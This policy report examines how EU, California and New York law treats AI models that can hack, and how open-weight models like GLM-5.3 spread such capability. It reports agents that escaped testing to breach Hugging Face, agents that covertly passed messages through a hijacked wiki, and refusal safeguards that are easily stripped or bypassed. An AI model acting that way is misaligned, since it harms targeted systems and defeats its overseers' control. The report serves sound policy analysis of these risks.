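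Checking the target would be more useful. A bank's tester should be able to attack the bank's servers and nobody else's, whatever his motives. Both companies now rely largely on customers' promises to stay within authorised systems. In June OpenAI said it would work with customers to add identifiers for the specific systems they operate or protect. If its safeguards could compare those identifiers with the system a model is about to attack, an account that was stolen or held by a dishonest customer would be much less useful for attacking anyone else's systems.

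## Cyber offence in European and US state law

The US government's framework for testing models before release is nominally voluntary, but the European Union, California and New York have passed binding laws for developers of the most advanced models. All three laws include hacking among a few risks serious enough to carry special duties.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its term for the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

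A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies that sign it get less paperwork and more legal certainty, while those that don't must prove in some other way that they meet the same duties. OpenAI is a full signatory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

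Signatories must assess at least four risks, which *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For a model that is good at hacking, a signatory has to:

1. model the risk, by working out how the model could contribute to a major attack and who might use it;
2. test what the model can do;
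3. define levels of acceptable risk and compare the results with them;
4. add safeguards and repeat the assessment until the risk is acceptable;
5. give its safety framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) tells signatories to consider the software around a model, called a scaffold, and the computing power available to the model in use. A company therefore can't rely on a test of the model alone if customers will run it with a good scaffold.

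The signatory chooses which level of risk is acceptable. It has to define its levels by measurable capabilities, but the code sets no score above which a model is too dangerous to sell, so two companies could get the same result on the same test and disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

### Enforcement since August

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require a company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

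So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. However, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

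On 11 September a journalist asked the European Commission about recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

OpenAI has told the AI Office about at least two incidents. One was the July breach of Hugging Face. In the other, agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had reported the wiki incident but would not say when. The date matters because the act requires reports "without undue delay", and the incident happened in the spring, but OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge it until 5 September. Outside researchers found it first. Companies can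 only report incidents they notice, so what the AI Office learns depends on how well they monitor their systems.

### Models still under test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. MLex (2026) points out that this does not cover real-world testing, but that it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a closed test and attacks someone else's systems. OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach.

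Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach but that future incidents like it may escape the duty. The duty may have applied partly because the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already gone to some customers in June. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act can cover models even if a company never releases them. The Commission could settle much of this with guidance. For now, the law is least clear about models in testing, which developers often run with fewer safeguards.

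### What California counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *California Enacts SB-53*, by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), describes four main duties. Developers must post a report on each new model before offering it to others, and must report critical safety incidents. Large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk.

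A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An analysis for the California Assembly lists three ways the model could do so:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
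- evading the control of its developer or user.

The weapons clause covers a model that helps a person, while the cyberattack clause covers only a model that acts without meaningful supervision. People approved the main steps of GTG-1002's campaign, so even if a similar campaign did a billion dollars of damage, the developer could argue that it fell outside the clause. The omission is strange because people directed the model in nearly all known criminal cases. The EU's code is broader and covers the help a model gives to human attackers, including by reducing the skill they need.

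### Thresholds that the developer writes

SB 53 lets the developer set the capability threshold. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe in its framework the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must then follow its framework and may not make misleading statements about whether it does.

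The state can therefore enforce a company's promise to stop work at a certain threshold. Vague commitments are harder to enforce, so companies have an incentive to write them. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends the general approach of SB 53, which lets companies design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and lets the state check their claims. The report argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but that waiting to regulate could leave the public exposed. The evidence this approach produces should help legislators write better rules later.

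That plan is reasonable, but it depends on the state getting the evidence. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm at least as serious as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test meant to elicit this and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the breach, the financial damage was limited, and it was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

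*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 after the governor vetoed his broader bill, called the omission a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend the law and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the Carnegie report still called for the state to get enough information about serious incidents.

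### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The final version omits the legislature's original ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk, reprinted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, matches SB 53's, including the clause on unsupervised cyberattacks.

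The rules differ mainly in their deadlines for reporting incidents. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) contrasts New York's 72 hours with California's 15 days. In the EU, according to the law firm BCLP, signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure caused by a model, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The legislative tracker BillTrack50 lists New York's penalties.

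| | EU code and AI Act | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports go to | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report an incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
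| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Can regulators block a release? | Yes | No | No |

For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. The California fine is less than the company's revenue for half an hour.

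A report filed quickly may also contain little information. New York requires the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's own internal use of the model. The new office can write further rules, though, so it may be able to require more without new legislation.

### One model under three laws

Suppose a large developer finds in early 2027, a month before a planned release, that its model can build zero-day exploits without human help. The company has signed the EU code, and the model has not harmed anyone.

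Under the EU code, a company must assess its model's risk of cyber offence and compare it with the level the company has set as acceptable. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It must send the AI Office a report on the model by the time sales begin, but it has to publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. Discovering an offensive capability does not count as a serious incident, so the deadlines for reporting such incidents do not apply. The Commission could restrict the model, but it might not hear about the problem until the release.

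In California, the company compares the model with the threshold in its framework. It must include a summary of its risk assessment in the report it posts at release, though it may leave out details that would endanger the public. If staff are already using the model, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a regular summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. New York's requirements are nearly the same, with the summaries going to its new office. Neither state can stop the release, but either can seek a penalty if the company breaks its own framework. Selling the model doesn't break the framework unless the company had promised to delay such a model.

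Nobody has to tell a government within days that a model with offensive cyber capabilities exists. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected findings and of advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, even when no harm has occurred. They also want minimum standards for risk assessments. Without them, a company that has to report only what its assessments find has a reason to look less carefully. Early notice would require almost nothing of the developer and give officials a few weeks to prepare, though a state agency would need experts who could judge what it received.

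### The case against OpenAI

Complaints about Astra began soon after its release. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the Midas Project said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. The group had made a similar complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. It alleges that hundreds of agents carried out the Hugging Face attack over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch.

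The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing how serious each case was. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide those details and answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with his office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

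The first page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and don't depend on its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta also asks for a court order against the risky testing, which would constrain OpenAI far more than a $1 million penalty. If he wins, general law may restrict the testing of models with strong hacking abilities more than SB 53 does.

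### Attempts to override the states

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so a lasting override would probably have to come from Congress or the courts.

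Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would preempt state AI laws. The bipartisan draft from June would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would override state laws, impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. In mid-November, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

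The Senate draft would let the US government block AI models, a power that California and New York lack, and its drafters could use that to justify overriding state law. If Congress passed the override without this power, a US developer with a new model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities would have fewer duties than it has now.

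## Open-weight models and how long restrictions hold

The restrictions on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra work because Anthropic and OpenAI run those models on servers they control. On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and about two weeks later it let anyone download the parameters.

A downloaded model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, so the developer never sees the requests and has no account to close. Whoever sets up the model can leave out the safety classifiers. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. A court could order Z.ai to take down the files, but people who had already downloaded them would still have copies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets anyone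 modify the model and pass it on.

An open-weight model's download includes its trained refusals, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that users can often reverse them easily.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, and never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other testers had similar results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reported that GLM-5.3 refused nothing when Irregular gave it 13 long attack scenarios. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, refused none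 of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI.

Monitoring by hosting companies remains a possible control on GLM-5.3. The model has hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so many people use it through these companies. Epoch AI's researchers tested this control in passing when they had GLM-5.3 attack Firefox in an offline environment. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, reported that no provider intervened, including Z.ai. They had described the work as a security exercise, as a real attacker could. A stricter provider might have stopped them, but an attacker can change providers or rent bare servers.

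### How far behind open-weight models are

In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models, which only their developers can run, in cybersecurity. The estimate, by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses the index Epoch AI had built to assess Mythos Preview. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the main scores:

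| Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to partners only | 165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between a closed model from March and one from April in ability, which puts it six to seven months behind as of the October estimate. The gap is only four to five months when measured to GLM-5.3's release in August. The shorter figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to withhold a model, because it is roughly how long the same level of ability took to become freely available.

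As of June, the index's benchmarks included ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyScenarioBench and AISI's simulated networks. Most of them measured how well a model writes exploits, and Epoch AI identified only one as explicitly about defence, so the lag is mainly in offensive capability. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

Other estimates are similar. AISI found that on 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, it matched closed models released just under seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and found that the length of hacking task a model could complete had also been doubling every 5.7 months. This implies that the best open-weight models could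 handle tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

Open-weight models seem to lag less in general ability than in hacking. In May, Epoch AI found that they had trailed by an average of four months since January. That average isn't strictly comparable with the hacking figure, which is a single reading taken well after the latest big open-weight release, when the gap had had time to grow. Some of the apparent difference may therefore come from the timing.

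### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Six to seven months later would be between 7 October and 7 November. GLM-5.3 arrived sooner, less than five months after the announcement, but fell somewhat short of Mythos Preview.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (trigger known flaws) | 84.5% | 83% |
| ExploitGym (write exploits, two hours each) | 105 of 869 | 157 of 898 |
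| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | 29.2% of runs |
| Epoch AI's index | 160 | 165 |

The first two GLM-5.3 results come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. CyberGym is close to saturated, so the tie there means little. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time and Mythos Preview 17%. Even with six hours per task, GLM-5.3 reached only 15%. Z.ai and Anthropic ran the test separately on slightly different sets of flaws, so the gap is approximate. If each CyScenarioBench scenario is run the same number of times, a model that can finish only 3 of the 13 scenarios can succeed in at most 23% of its runs, and the actual rate was probably lower.

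Irregular nonetheless called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. Reflection's Beam, released later, completed none of the long scenarios. In a separate test that asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successes examined. The model output remembered code even when told not to. It may therefore be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar programs than such tests suggest, though Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too.

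Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Abdullahi's (2026) more cautious "nears", in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, fits the numbers better. But the difference is small. The best closed models gained 14 points on Epoch AI's index between March and September, and at that rate GLM-5.3's five-point shortfall is about two months of progress.

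Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, may have closed the gap since. Its parameters were due for release in early November, and Ament and colleagues thought, based on early benchmark results, that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. Alex Stamos predicted in April that a comparable open-weight model was about six months away, and his forecast was at worst slightly early.

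### What developers do before release

Z.ai took some precautions. It published GLM-5.3's scores on hacking benchmarks and held back the parameters for about two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai would use the time to complete security assessments and strengthen its safeguards, and would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users.

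Two weeks is about half the shortest deadline Anthropic will give maintainers starting in January, so the partners could not have repaired much. Z.ai can restrict access to verified users only on its own service, since people who download the model don't have to verify anything. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement within days by warning about open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best.

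GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its gains came from additional training. Z.ai writes in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it did more of this training. The model's ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months. People who download GLM-5.3 can also train it further, so a developer's test before release gives only a lower limit on what the model may later do.

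A developer could instead leave material about exploits out of the training data, so that removing the refusals would unlock less. Z.ai does not mention such filtering in its card. Filtering out hacking material would probably be hard to do without making the model worse at programming, because finding and fixing flaws require much of the same knowledge. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety but that a combination could meaningfully reduce the risk.

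Governments and researchers have tested several other Chinese models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) on 23 July, about a week before the planned release of the Moonshot model's parameters. That was early enough to warn defenders, though neither institute can block a release. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

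*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from China's Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of models including earlier ones from Z.ai and Moonshot. The models solved the easier puzzles quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered from errors. By October, an open-weight model could finish some long attacks and recover from failed approaches, so a reassuring test result can go out of date within a year.

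These models are also getting cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

### China's draft export controls

The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China could do more than any other country to slow their spread. On 16 October its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that one stated aim is to prevent misuse, and that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable.

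The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. This makes sense because a licence can't recall files that people have already copied. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. An official might therefore have to approve a new model's parameters before a company publishes them, which is the last point at which any government can stop a release. How much this slows open-weight models depends on how readily officials approve them. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

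The Chinese draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad, but not letting foreigners use one through a website, app or API. In June, the US Commerce Department instead treated foreigners' use of Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers as an export. The Chinese approach is better targeted at limiting misuse, because a developer can still monitor foreigners who use its servers and cut them off.

### The case for wide availability

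Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions may mostly hurt defenders if attackers will soon have comparable models anyway. Saxe says that defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack, so they can search it for flaws before they release it.

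Saxe thinks defenders also have more to gain than attackers. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so a better model adds little to such a team's abilities. Defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools. He points out that AI able to write convincing fraudulent messages has been available for years without transforming crime.

He also argues that serious attackers avoid closed models because the developer may catch them. They can take an open-weight model, remove its refusals and train it further for hacking, which may make it more useful than a closed one. Restricting closed models would then deprive defenders of the best tools while barely hindering attackers. Uren had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview a few days earlier, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026).

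Saxe wants closed models to be widely available, with monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response as safeguards. Fable 5 already comes fairly close to this. He still disagrees with Anthropic, mainly over how much the public version should refuse and whether penetration testers should need approval first.

His more radical proposal is for American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would give attackers more capability that they could use unobserved, but he thinks it would be worse for democracies to depend on models that China indirectly controls and that may run commands on their most important servers. He doesn't estimate the size of either risk. Irregular's finding that GLM-5.3 ignored explicit restrictions is a reason to be careful about giving it such access, though OpenAI's models behaved much worse when they broke into Hugging Face.

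Openness also means that nobody can change or withdraw a model that a user runs privately, as AISI notes. This benefit has mattered more since the June shutdown.

### What a delay of months is worth

A restriction can be useful even if it lasts only five months. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If developers restrict each new model at first, and the lag stays the same, defenders keep their lead even though each restriction expires.

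Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows what attackers gain when the delay ends. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, which creates a patch gap. GLM-5.3 worked back from those fixes to compromise all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information public when each version came out. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on the computer.

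Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours for each attack and needed as little as 12. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total, mostly on building and testing their setup, so a first-time attacker would need either more than $1,000 or an existing setup from someone else. Similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed another, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it.

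Before open-weight models reached this level, such an attack took either a lot of time and expertise or access to a restricted model. Attackers who had neither therefore couldn't use it against Firefox's 200 million users in the months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which shortens the patch gap, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days.

Slow patching makes delay more valuable, because each month lets more users install old fixes, but it also means a short delay leaves most of the problem in place. By November, more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out, open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

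### The facts in dispute

Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored services is only partly right so far. Every attacker in Anthropic's threat reports used Claude, and some were spies or organised criminals with plenty to lose. But Anthropic can't see the attackers who avoided Claude. Axios also reported in August that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Better evidence would have to come from break-in investigators recording which model an attacker used whenever they can tell. If most of the serious damage came from open-weight models, restrictions on closed ones would be hard to justify.

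It is also unclear whether lack of access holds defenders back. Saxe's list of urgent work includes removing exposed administrator pages, turning on a second login check and updating old software. Organisations could do nearly all of that with public models or none, so withholding the strongest model barely slows it. The backlog of reported but unrepaired flaws also suggests that defenders lack people more than models. However, a company that writes its own software may have flaws that nobody with Mythos Preview has looked for. Comparing how quickly similar organisations with and without early access repaired serious flaws would show how much the restriction delayed repairs.

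The value of the head start is easier to test. Researchers could run GLM-5.3 against the April 2026 versions of widely used programs and against the versions most people had installed when its weights came out. If it broke into far fewer of the later versions, defenders used the delay well. If the results were nearly the same, Anthropic's restriction postponed the attacks without making them much harder.
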